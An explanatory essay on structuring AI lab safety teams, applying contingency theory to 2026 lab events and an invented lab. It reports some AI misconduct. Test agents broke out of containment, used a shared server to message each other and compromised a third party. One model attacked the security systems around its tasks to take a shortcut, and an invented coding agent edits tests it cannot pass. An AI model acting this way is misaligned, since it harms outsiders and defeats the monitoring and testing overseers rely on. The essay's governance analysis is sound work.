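# How AI Labs Should Organize Safety Teams When Capabilities Change Fast

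## What safety teams at AI labs do and how they can be arranged

AI labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train large general-purpose AI models, use them in their own work and sell access to them. Well-known labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ specialists who try to find out what harm a new model could do, through misuse or its own unwanted actions, and who build protections against it. These specialists can work in a separate department that reviews other teams' models, or alongside the engineers who build them. In either arrangement, someone must have the power to call a halt. The choice of arrangement matters more when models change quickly, and in 2026 they have changed fast enough that a lab's safety rules can become outdated within a year.

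### The work that a lab has to organize

Safety teams at AI labs do roughly six jobs: testing for dangerous capabilities, alignment research, building safeguards, monitoring models in use, responding to incidents, and advising on release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes nearly all of this work as it was done for one model, GPT-6 Astra, in the summer of 2026.

Capability testers check whether a model can do something gravely harmful, such as breaking into well-defended computers. OpenAI sets capability thresholds in advance and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. A model reaches the top threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. Much of the testers' job seems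 to be replacing tests that are no longer informative. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that V8's maintainers hadn't known about. In sessions led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

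Alignment research tries to make models do what their developers and users intend and stay within the limits they set. OpenAI tested Astra on very hard hacking exercises in which the model could take a shortcut by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the earliest stage to how it grades answers during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards. People who do this work need to be able to change how models are trained, which may be a reason to place them close to the training teams.

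Safeguards limit what a user can get out of a capable model. OpenAI trains some of them into the model itself. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are applied outside the model, such as automatic filters, stricter limits for risky accounts, and a rule that only a small group of testers gets the strongest hacking abilities at first.

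Automated systems then monitor the model's reasoning and actions while it works and stop any task that looks unauthorized. OpenAI warns customers that these systems will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no visible link to cybersecurity. Someone therefore has to keep tuning them, and product teams have an interest in how that is done. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models and every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

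Incident response begins when other protections fail. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test compromised a third party's systems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some training stopped for two weeks and some larger runs for longer, with one large run restarting only on August 28. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. An incident can therefore change who does safety work as well as what they do.

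The remaining task is advising on release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from across the company, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and a committee of the board of directors oversees leadership's decisions on those recommendations. The group can advise going ahead, testing further or strengthening protections, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision with leadership. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting these rules, so they may not last.

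Safety advice also increasingly matters before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that can block a model from use inside the company. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should require structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A lab that adopts all this has to make safety decisions during training, before internal use and before release, and it needs people with the right knowledge at each point.

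### Seat, reporting line and stop authority

OpenAI writes "we" throughout its account of Astra and never names the teams that ran the tests or ordered the pauses. That is normal for a company announcement, but it obscures the organizational question, which is actually three questions that people often treat as one.

Safety teams can be arranged differently in three ways. The first is where safety staff sit, meaning whom they work with every day. This mostly determines what they find out and how early. The second is their reporting line, the chain of managers who set their pay, promotion and priorities. This determines what they risk by bringing bad news and who can tell them to drop a line of inquiry. The third is stop authority, the recognized power to halt a training run, an internal use or a release. A lab can give a different person the power to halt each one.

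An invented lab, Harrow, illustrates the difference. It has 200 staff, including a research group that trains its models, a product team that sells a coding agent, and a small central safety office. Dana, a safety specialist, sits with the coding-agent team and goes to its morning meetings. She is the first to notice that the new version of the agent has started editing the tests it cannot pass. Her manager is the head of safety, who decides her raise and has no launch date to meet. Dana therefore appears with the product team on the seating plan and under central safety on the organization chart. Neither document shows that she has no power to block a release, which only the chief executive can do.

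Suppose Harrow changes only her manager, so that she now reports to the head of the coding-agent product. She sits in the same place and notices the same odd behavior just as soon, but the person who will judge her year is the person whose launch she is about to delay. Or suppose Harrow leaves her in the same seat, under the head of safety, and gives her the power to hold any release for two days while others look at the evidence. She can then act on a worry immediately instead of only passing it upwards.

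Stop authority is different from the power to advise and from the technical ability to stop a model. The Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI can recommend against a deployment, but leadership can reject the recommendation. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI can cut off a model's output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. It also reported that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The 35 seconds don't include the time spent deciding whether to give the order. Who may give it, and how long they argue first, depends on the organization. The automatic stop is an exception because the lab has made the decision in advance, so nobody needs the courage to order a stop at the time.

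### From a central board to embedded staff

Most proposals for organizing safety work lie on a range from central review boards to embedded safety staff. A central review board is a standing body outside the teams that build models. It reviews their work and recommends or decides whether it may proceed. Embedded safety staff are specialists who work day to day inside a research or product team. Dana's original job at Harrow, which was based in a team but reported to a central manager, falls in between. So would a central office that lent people to each team for the last month before a launch, or a board whose members all came from the product teams. Labs also move along the range, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it merged safety with research.

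The labels can be misleading. "Board" sounds more powerful than "embedded," but a board may only advise, while a lab can give an embedded specialist the power to halt a run. Saying only that a lab has centralized its safety work, or spread it through its teams, usually describes where staff sit or whom they report to and doesn't specify who can stop a model.

### How fast things are changing

Google DeepMind is the clearest recent example of frequent releases. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one every twelve days. Earlier, models in Google's cheaper, faster Flash line came out roughly every four weeks, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). 9to5Google reported that Google's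 stated aim was to release Flash models "almost at a monthly cadence".

Models' abilities have also improved quickly, as scores on a test called ARC-AGI-3 show, though the scores depend on the setup. The test puts a model into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the model has to explore and work them out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a more generous one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, a result Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra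 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and 100% on the more generous one, as Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. This difference greatly affects the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same sort of change applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. The safer way to measure the year's progress is to use only the standard setup, where scores rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months. Describing it as a climb from under 1% to 100% would be misleading because that mixes the two setups.

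ARC-AGI-3 matters to safety staff because it shows how quickly their assumptions can become wrong, although it does not measure anything dangerous. A plan written in March on the assumption that models do very badly in unfamiliar environments would have been out of date by September, and whoever wrote it might well have been working on something else by then.

### More releases, or new kinds of risk

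These figures mix how often labs release models with how much each model changes. A lab may release more often while each model stays much like the one before. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, one point above Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. When a model changes this little, safety staff can largely repeat the tests they ran a few weeks earlier.

A lab may also face a kind of risk it has not handled before. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below "Critical". By September it had a Critical model, which its rules require it to safeguard during development as well as at release. The change can also come from a model's behavior. During limited internal use of a model that works alone for long periods, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in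 an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused access, used the failures to build new tests and a new kind of monitoring, and then restored access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said in August that such surprises were forcing labs to rethink some of their safety assumptions.

Risk can change at a completely different pace from product launches. A lab could ship ten small updates without meeting any new danger, or have serious incidents in a month when it ships nothing. The long-running model misbehaved while in internal use, and the model whose escape led OpenAI to pause training was unreleased.

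They also put different strains on an organization. When releases are frequent and familiar, the safety team knows what questions to ask but has difficulty getting through them all. If Harrow's review board met every four weeks and the lab released a model every twelve days, the average model would wait two weeks for review, longer than the gap between releases. The natural remedy is to write the tests once, automate them, set the pass marks in advance and let people close to the release run them. OpenAI has partly done this, using automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates and slower expert studies to check that those tests still measure the right things. Organization theorists call a structure with fixed rules and roles like these mechanistic.

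Nobody has yet written a test for a new kind of risk. The first evidence may be that someone is puzzled by something a model did, and that observation has to reach people who can make sense of it, who may work in another department. That favors the looser structure that the same theorists call organic. Yet the response may disrupt work far beyond the team that noticed the problem. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident delayed frontier research across the company, and it is hard to imagine a specialist in one product team ordering that alone. Knowledge of a new risk thus tends to be local, while the response affects the whole company, which is a reason to separate where safety staff work from where the authority to stop work sits.

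Someone also has to decide whether each release is routine or novel. A one-point gain on a general index is decent evidence that a model is similar to earlier ones, but the index does not measure dangerous abilities, and a model can change little on average while changing a lot in one ability. If a lab reviews routine updates quickly and novel models carefully, whoever classifies the releases has considerable power, whatever their title, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the model is in use.

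## What contingency theory says about structure and the pace of change

Contingency theory holds that no structure is best everywhere and that an organization does well when its structure fits its circumstances. It is the main body of research on whether routine and unfamiliar work need different kinds of organization, and it grew out of studies of manufacturers in the 1950s and 1960s, some in settled trades and some in industries where the technology kept changing. It is the obvious theory for a lab to consult when deciding how to organize its safety work, although the evidence for it is patchier than its prominence in management textbooks suggests.

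### Burns and Stalker on firms entering electronics

After the Second World War, British policymakers tried to build an electronics industry in Scotland and northern England. Some of the firms came from unrelated industries, such as makers of wooden railway ties that tried to switch to computer components. Tom Burns and George Stalker interviewed about 300 people at firms going through changes of this kind (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, *Dusty Books?*, 2018).

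Burns and Stalker's *The Management of Innovation* (1961) describes two ways of running a company. In a mechanistic company, managers split the work into specialized jobs with fixed duties, methods and powers. Orders go down the hierarchy and reports come back up, and only the people at the top are supposed to see the whole. In an organic company, people keep redefining their jobs as they work with others. They consult colleagues of any rank and can't dismiss a problem as another department's responsibility. Whoever knows most about a question takes the lead on it.

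Burns and Stalker argue for the organic form when technology is changing. In a stable industry, managers can divide up the work once and the division stays right for years, but new technology brings problems that belong to no existing job. A mechanistic company then either lets such a problem fall between departments or sends it up to a boss who knows less about it than the person who found it. One design engineer told Burns and Stalker that when designers hand a finished design to production, "you get tennis games played with the responsibility". When faults came back months later, the designers were busy with something else and saw them as an annoyance caused by whoever reported them. The same could happen at an AI lab if a safety tester keeps sending back odd results from the last model to a training team that has moved on to the next one.

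The organic form has costs that its admirers tend to overlook. Burns and Stalker found that managers were often chronically anxious about what they were supposed to be doing, and that many of them longed for clearer roles. Burns and Stalker thought the form could not work without this unease. Organic companies also have to replace the missing rules with shared beliefs, including a commitment to the firm's success and to technical progress and expansion. This is probably harmless in an electronics firm, but it is awkward for safety staff, since part of their job is to doubt whether the next step of progress should go ahead. They may need to question the same enthusiasm that the organic form uses to coordinate people.

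Burns and Stalker were also less dogmatic than their reputation suggests. They treated the two forms as ends of a scale, and said that a company could move back and forth between them and often contains both. They said top managers should judge how fast conditions are changing and choose a structure to match. At a lab, this is the same judgment as deciding whether a new model is routine or novel, but it applies to the whole organization instead of one release.

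Hinings and colleagues argue that Burns and Stalker's book is mainly about how hard it is for a mechanistic company to change, and that later readers have missed this. Such companies responded to novelty by creating more specialist posts and committees. Burns and Stalker regarded this as a pathology because it applied the bureaucratic method to problems that the method had already failed to handle. A lab that answers every new risk by setting up another committee may be doing the same thing. A review board would avoid this problem if the people who understand a new risk could go to it directly and change its decisions, rather than having to go through the usual channels.

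### Lawrence and Lorsch on departments that differ

Burns and Stalker mostly wrote about whole companies. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School noticed that departments of the same company can face different conditions. Their *Organization and Environment* (1967) compared six firms in plastics, two in food and two in containers. They chose these industries because their environments differed. Plastics was changing fastest, and containers was the most stable.

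They measured differentiation and integration. Differentiation is how far departments differ in outlook and working style. They scored it on four dimensions: how formal a department's structure is, how long its people wait for results, whether managers attend more to the task or to relationships, and which goals people care about. Integration is how well the departments work together, which they scored by asking executives to rate the relations between each pair of departments. An article the two men published the same year covers six firms. According to Talking About Organizations' *Contingency Theory*, it used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives to compare sales, production and research departments, and found that the most economically successful firms achieved both differentiation and integration.

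A plastics research department worked on uncertain science and might wait years to learn whether an idea was any good, while factory managers knew by evening how the day had gone. Each department did better when it organized itself for its own conditions, so research was looser and more patient than the factory. But a new plastic needed both departments, plus sales, and people who differ that much find it hard to agree. The best plastics firms let the departments differ and put a lot of effort into connecting them. Successful container firms needed less of that effort because their departments faced similar, predictable conditions, and the ordinary chain of command could handle most of the coordination.

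Hinings and colleagues point out that firms also did badly with too much integration, or with the wrong kind, a part of the result that summaries often leave out. Adding meetings is therefore not a safe default. However, the samples are tiny. The contrast with containers rests on two firms, and some companies may have coordinated well because they were already prospering and could afford people to do it.

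Integrators did much of the connecting in plastics. Their formal job was to bring departments together. Lawrence and Lorsch found that effective integrators owed their influence more to their knowledge than to their rank, and that their outlook lay between those of the departments they linked. A lab wants much the same from a safety specialist who sits with a product team. It can get the role wrong by letting safety staff drift towards the product team's goals and deadlines. They would be easy to work with, and executives' ratings of how well everyone gets along would go up, but the lab would have given up what Lawrence and Lorsch called differentiation. The best firms did well because they combined differentiation with integration.

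Better evidence on integrators comes from *Organizational adaptation to interdependence shifts* (Stan and Puranam, 2017), a study of British IVF clinics after a change in regulation forced them to alter their workflows. The study compared how much clinics with integrators changed after the new rule with how much other clinics changed. This differences-in-differences design cancels out lasting differences between clinics. Integrators helped clinics adapt without relying on formal authority, even though the change could disrupt workflows in ways that nobody fully understood.

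This study probably applies to AI labs better than any other in this tradition. The work is scientific, the change came suddenly, and the design is much stronger than a comparison of ten firms. But every clinic knew that the rule had changed, and a lab may not know that its model has changed. Clinic staff also presumably all wanted to comply. Persuasion may be enough when everyone wants the same outcome, but it may fall short when the person trying to persuade others wants to delay a launch.

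### Galbraith on overloaded hierarchies

These studies report that organizations in fast-changing conditions tend to have looser structures or do more connecting work, but they do less to explain why a hierarchy should struggle. Jay Galbraith offered an explanation in *Organization Design* (1974), building on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of how much information people can process. Galbraith defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. By this definition, retesting a model that barely differs from the last one involves little uncertainty, even if the tests are difficult, because the testers already know what they need to find out.

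When the gap is small, an organization can coordinate by rules. Rules cannot cover situations that nobody foresaw, so people take those to a manager, who passes the ones they cannot settle up another level. Organizations can reduce the number of these questions a little by setting targets and letting people decide how to meet them. But as the gap widens, exceptions multiply and managers have no more time to handle them. Eventually the hierarchy overloads, and decisions are made late or by people who have not had time to understand the question.

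Suppose staff at Harrow, the invented lab, send the head of safety eight puzzling observations a week, and the head of safety has time to examine ten. Every observation gets an answer. Then a new kind of model raises the number of observations to fourteen a week. Four a week now go unexamined, and after three months the backlog is 52, even though everyone works as hard and as carefully as before. An unknown number of those 52 are serious problems, because the head of safety can't tell which observations matter without examining them.

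Galbraith listed four responses, two that reduce the amount of information that has to move through the organization and two that increase how much it can handle.

An organization can create slack by accepting longer schedules, more spare resources or lower performance, so that fewer things have to be coordinated exactly. For a safety team, slack would be a longer gap between finishing a model and releasing it, or a margin below a capability threshold wide enough that a small measurement error doesn't matter. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident was an expensive, unplanned form of slack. Slack causes delay, which puts constant pressure on a lab in a race.

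It can also create self-contained tasks, giving each group everything it needs to do its job without waiting for a shared department. At Harrow, the coding-agent team would get its own safety testers, its own computing budget and the right to settle ordinary cases. This is roughly what people mean by embedding safety staff. But if Harrow has only one person who really understands biological weapons, it cannot put her in six teams. One team may also spend a month discovering what another already knows.

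Investing in vertical information systems means getting more and better information to the people at the top. Automated tests, monitoring and a good summary of both would let a central board oversee far more models than it could by reading reports. This is the obvious way to keep central review workable, and it may be enough when releases are frequent and familiar. But these systems report only what someone thought to measure, so they help much more with the volume of information than with its novelty.

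Finally, an organization can create lateral relations, which let people in different departments settle matters between themselves instead of referring them to senior managers. Galbraith's versions range from direct conversation, through liaison roles, task forces and integrators, to a matrix structure in which people have two bosses. Dana, who sits with the coding-agent team but reports to the head of safety, is a modest example. Lateral relations take a lot of time, and they can leave someone like Dana unsure whose priorities come first.

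Galbraith added that an organization that chooses none of the four gets slack by default, in the form of lower performance. On an engineering project, this means a late delivery or a higher cost. At a lab whose launch date is fixed, it is likely to mean a weaker safety review, with fewer tests or less thought about each result. This may be the most useful warning in the literature for AI labs, because when the work grows and the structure stays the same, the standard falls without anyone deciding to lower it.

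On this view, central boards and embedded staff are only two of the available responses to overload, and a lab can combine them with slack or better monitoring. Overload can occur without cowardice or bad faith, so a lab full of conscientious people could still suffer from it.

### Perrow's dilemma

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, was interested in systems that leave no time to wait for information, unlike the decisions that interested Galbraith. He sorted systems by two properties, which he explains in *Accidents, Normal*. The first is whether their parts interact in simple, linear ways or in complex ways that designers cannot fully foresee. The second is how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly and there is little slack to absorb it, while a loosely coupled system allows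 delays and substitutions. The table gives some of his examples and the kind of control his reasoning favors for each combination.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams: centralized control | Nuclear plants: centralized and decentralized control at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines: either can work | Universities, research and development firms: decentralized control |

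Tight coupling favors central control because events move fast and only people at the top of the organization can see the state of the whole system, while complexity favors local control because only people close to the work can make sense of several small failures combining in a strange way. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control, which Perrow thought would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organization to provide. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign the system, which would make it less efficient. He also found that risky systems were usually too centralized, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers.

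Three Mile Island complicates his own argument a little. Four failures, each easy to handle separately, combined to give the operators readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening, and without that insight the whole core might have melted. Being close to the machinery was not enough. It helped that the newcomer saw the same evidence without having spent two hours believing the wrong explanation.

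An AI lab fits in more than one cell of the table. As a research firm it belongs with the universities, and much of its work is loosely coupled. OpenAI, for example, could stop some training for two weeks and then resume it. But an agent that can run code and reach the internet can do damage in seconds, as OpenAI's hacking test did to a third party. How tightly coupled the work is depends on what the lab has connected the model to. Labs can therefore apply a form of Perrow's remedy by cutting a model's network access, which is much cheaper than rebuilding a reactor. Doing so also makes the model less useful, so there will be constant pressure to reconnect it.

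Another advantage for labs is that pausing a training run is rarely dangerous, whereas any intervention in a running reactor can make things worse. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators' mistake was to cut back the water injected into the reactor. A distant manager who half understands a problem can therefore order a pause in training with much less risk than one giving orders to a reactor crew. This eases the dilemma during development, but less so after release, when customers may depend on the model for something important.

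Perrow later qualified his views. When the date change in 2000 did not cause widespread computer failures, he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, and that his theory suited single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft. He also stressed that most accidents come from ordinary, preventable failures, which pressure to produce makes more likely. High-reliability researchers, who study organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, are more hopeful than Perrow that training and shared safety goals can overcome the dilemma.

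### How well the theory has held up

Early studies supported contingency theory, but later ones often did not. *Structural Contingency Revisited*, by Ellis, Almor and Shenkar, says that research after the 1960s did not consistently find that turbulent environments go with organic structures, or that firms perform better when their structure fits their environment. One of the unsupportive studies it lists is Johannes Pennings's 1975 test of the theory on branch offices of a brokerage firm. Pennings measured, among other things, how often changing conditions had forced an office to change what it did, how much its number of active customers had shifted, and what share of local people put money into various investments. He found that fit made little difference to how effective the offices were.

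Pennings tested the theory's central claim directly, and the result counts against it. It isn't conclusive, because branches of one brokerage share a head office and use many of the same procedures, so their structures may not have varied enough for fit to matter. But an AI lab is in a somewhat similar position. It usually chooses between arrangements inside one company, under one chief executive, so Pennings's result is a reason to doubt that changing the arrangement will make a large difference by itself.

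Part of the confusion comes from researchers using "uncertainty" to mean different things. Ellis and colleagues reviewed the definitions in studies published between 1960 and 1991. Some researchers had counted the countries a firm served, others had recorded how much nursing techniques varied between patients, and others had asked managers how well they could predict competitors. Ellis and colleagues argue that only perceived change makes decision makers feel uncertain, and that the number or variety of things they deal with does not. They also cite John Child, who split variability into how often things change, how different each change is from the last, and how irregular the pattern is. The first two match the contrast at AI labs between frequent, familiar releases and new kinds of risk.

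The measures of structure have the same problem. Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017), in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, reviewed studies using Burns and Stalker's two types and found that researchers had defined and measured them inconsistently, which makes the results hard to combine. They also found that researchers had largely neglected what it is like to work in each structure. That gap matters here because an organic structure could plausibly fail by leaving safety specialists tired and anxious.

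Lex Donaldson, the theory's best-known defender, argued in *The Contingency Theory of Organizations* (2001) that these results don't refute the idea of fit. When a firm's circumstances change, he says, it falls out of fit and its performance drops, which eventually pushes it to adopt a structure that fits again. If so, most firms are fairly close to fit at any given time, and a study that compares them will find few bad misfits. Errors in measuring structure and environment then shrink the observed effect further. Both points are statistically sound, but they also make the theory harder to refute, since a weak result can always be attributed to weak measurement.

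*Horses for Courses*, an article on the structure of multinational companies, uses a questionnaire survey covering subsidiaries of 66 large firms in ten countries and reports that firms whose organization fits their environment perform better. It calls fit one of the few "simple and robust findings in organization theory", but also calls the concept "insensitive to the reality of constant flux". For an AI lab, this limitation matters more than the finding, because a structure can fit a set of conditions only if they last long enough for the organization to settle into that structure.

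Some version of the theory is probably true, since the same structure is unlikely to suit a container factory and an electronics laboratory equally well. But the research does not justify much confidence about how large the effect is or where to draw the line between stable and changing conditions.

### From profits to preventing disasters

Nearly all these studies measured commercial or operating performance, which is a bigger problem for AI labs. Lawrence and Lorsch asked which firms were economically successful, and Pennings asked which brokerage offices were effective. A safety team tries to prevent failures that are rare and may be severe, so its success differs from commercial or operating success in several ways.

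A company can do well on average while failing often. An electronics firm that loses money on six of ten new products may still thrive, so it benefits from a loose structure that generates many attempts. But an AI lab can't make up for one catastrophic release with nine good ones. A structure that improves typical results might therefore be the wrong choice for safety if it also makes the worst results a little more likely.

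Feedback is also much poorer. Suppose a good structure gives a lab a 1% chance of a severe accident each year and a bad one gives it 2%. Over five years, the first lab has a 95% chance of having no severe accidents and the second has a 90% chance, so nobody could tell the two structures apart from their records. Perrow reports that after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government worked out that American plants had had 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential over 20 years. The other conditions for a disaster, such as the wind direction or a crowd of people nearby, had not been present, and managers at those plants could easily have credited their organization for what was really luck.

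This particularly weakens Donaldson's argument that firms return to fit because they notice that misfit lowers their performance. A lab whose safety structure no longer fits its models may see no drop in performance. Its releases might even speed up, because a weak review takes less time. The lab would then have an incentive to keep the weak structure until something went badly wrong.

The theory's explanations carry over to labs better than its statistical findings do, because some of them don't depend on profits. Galbraith's idea of overload concerns how much information people can handle, and that limit applies in a safety office as much as in a sales department. Perrow was already writing about accidents. Labs could also test these explanations without waiting for a disaster, for example by recording how long worrying observations take to reach someone who can act on them, and how many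 never do.

### What a lab can take from it

Within those limits, the theory makes fairly definite predictions. A lab that uses one procedure for both routine updates and new kinds of risk will handle one of them badly. A central board that examines every exception itself is likely to fall behind as models become stranger, even if the number of releases stays the same. A lab whose safety staff think very differently from its product staff will probably need more people to connect them, and cutting those people to save money will probably do more harm than it appears to.

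Perrow's work also implies that if a model can do harm before people have time to meet, the lab should give one person or group the power to stop it, or set the conditions for stopping it in advance. The lab should leave more of the judgment to the people who know the model best when there is time.

The theory does not specify how much novelty justifies changing the structure, and no study gives a figure that a lab could use. The theory is also little help when the pace itself keeps changing. Reorganizing takes months, during which people are still learning who their new colleagues are, and a lab that reorganized for each new model would never finish. Ellis and colleagues suggest that when conditions change too fast for a new structure, organizations fall back on learning within the old one. For a safety team, that might mean reviewing every near miss and rewriting its tests afterwards, wherever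 its members sit in the organization.

Contingency theorists also wrote almost nothing about reporting lines. Burns and Stalker knew that careers and rivalries shape what people do at work, and wrote about both at length. But later theorists treated structure mainly as a way of getting information to the right place, and tended to assume that people who have the information will use it. That assumption is risky in Dana's case if the head of the coding-agent product decides her raise.

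## The case for a central review board

A central review board would put Dana's worries in front of people whose pay doesn't depend on the coding agent. Supporters of central review also argue that a board can spot dangers that cross teams, hold every team to the same standard and get more use out of scarce experts. These are good arguments, and banking offers some evidence for them. But NASA had several layers of central review in 1986 and still launched the space shuttle Challenger with seals its engineers distrusted.

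### What a board can do that a team can't

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved a risk that spanned several teams. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's agents wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service for fetching software components. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they used the files to leave each other messages, and they reached the internet through the same service. People running a hacking test have little reason to think about a package server, whose own team has little reason to expect agents to pass messages through it. A central review board might have missed the connection too, but it could at least have asked every team what its systems shared with the others, a question no single team is well placed to answer.

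One reason to have a central board set a single standard is that one lenient team can cause most of a lab's violations. Suppose Harrow had five product teams, and each set its own limit on how often an agent may exceed its permissions. Four choose 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the fifth, which has a customer waiting, chooses 1 in 100. If all five run the same number of tasks and just meet their limits, the fifth team causes about 96% of the lab's violations. A single board would also stop teams from seeking out a lenient reviewer.

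Besides easing the shortage of specialists, pooling expertise gives reviewers broader experience. Someone who reviews twenty models a year learns which odd results are worth worrying about, while a specialist who stays with one product may see only three models. A board can also keep a record of its decisions for the next team with the same problem to use.

Independence is the argument people find most convincing, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, because a central board isn't necessarily independent. A board of product heads wouldn't be, nor would a board of safety specialists if the chief executive chose them, set their pay and could ignore their advice.

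### Review bodies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

All three labs have central review, but company management still makes the ordinary decision to release a model. OpenAI's rules are in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the earlier document for deployment decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind revised its equivalent, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in February and September 2025.

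| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers review** | A frontier model for outside users, a much more capable internal agent, or a big change in how people can use an existing model | A model reaching an alert threshold, set to give warning of a dangerous ability | The calendar: a Risk Report every three to six months, plus extra analyses of markedly riskier models |
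| **What evidence goes in** | A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Test results, a response plan and, before general release, a safety case | A Risk Report with internal feedback and usually some from outside |
| **Who advises** | Safety Advisory Group | Testers and safety researchers | Internal experts, and sometimes outside reviewers |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate | Company councils | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
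| **Who can overrule** | The board of directors; its safety committee can halt a release | The framework names nobody | Board and trust approval is compulsory in one kind of case |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the knowledge advantages of a central board but little of the independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. Leadership can also decide without the group, so members can't delay a launch by refusing to finish their review. The group does have one important power, to decide whether a doubtful case needs review. But incremental updates and smaller models trained from larger ones normally need review only if their abilities have jumped unexpectedly, and someone outside the group presumably has to notice the jump first.

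At OpenAI, the power to stop a release lies higher up, with the Safety and Security Committee. When the company restructured its business in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general set conditions for keeping the nonprofit in charge of safety. Under those conditions, the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds (Delaware News, 2025). On safety questions, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Of the powers that the three labs describe, this is the clearest authority outside management to stop a release. But the committee is far removed from the people running the tests, and it can use this power only if it learns of a problem in time.

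OpenAI has since added more safety reviews. Under the rules it published in November 2026, a model has to pass one before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and if people disagree, the group decides. It is less clear who will give the group evidence about catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

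Google DeepMind's councils have a stronger formal role because they approve plans instead of only advising on them. The February 2025 framework names the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the appropriate council reviews the response plan. If the model has reached a dangerous capability level, a governance body must also accept the safety case before general release. In September 2025, the company extended this kind of review to large internal deployments. However, the February framework lists the councils with "and/or" and sets no rule for disagreements, so an outsider can't tell whose refusal would stop a launch.

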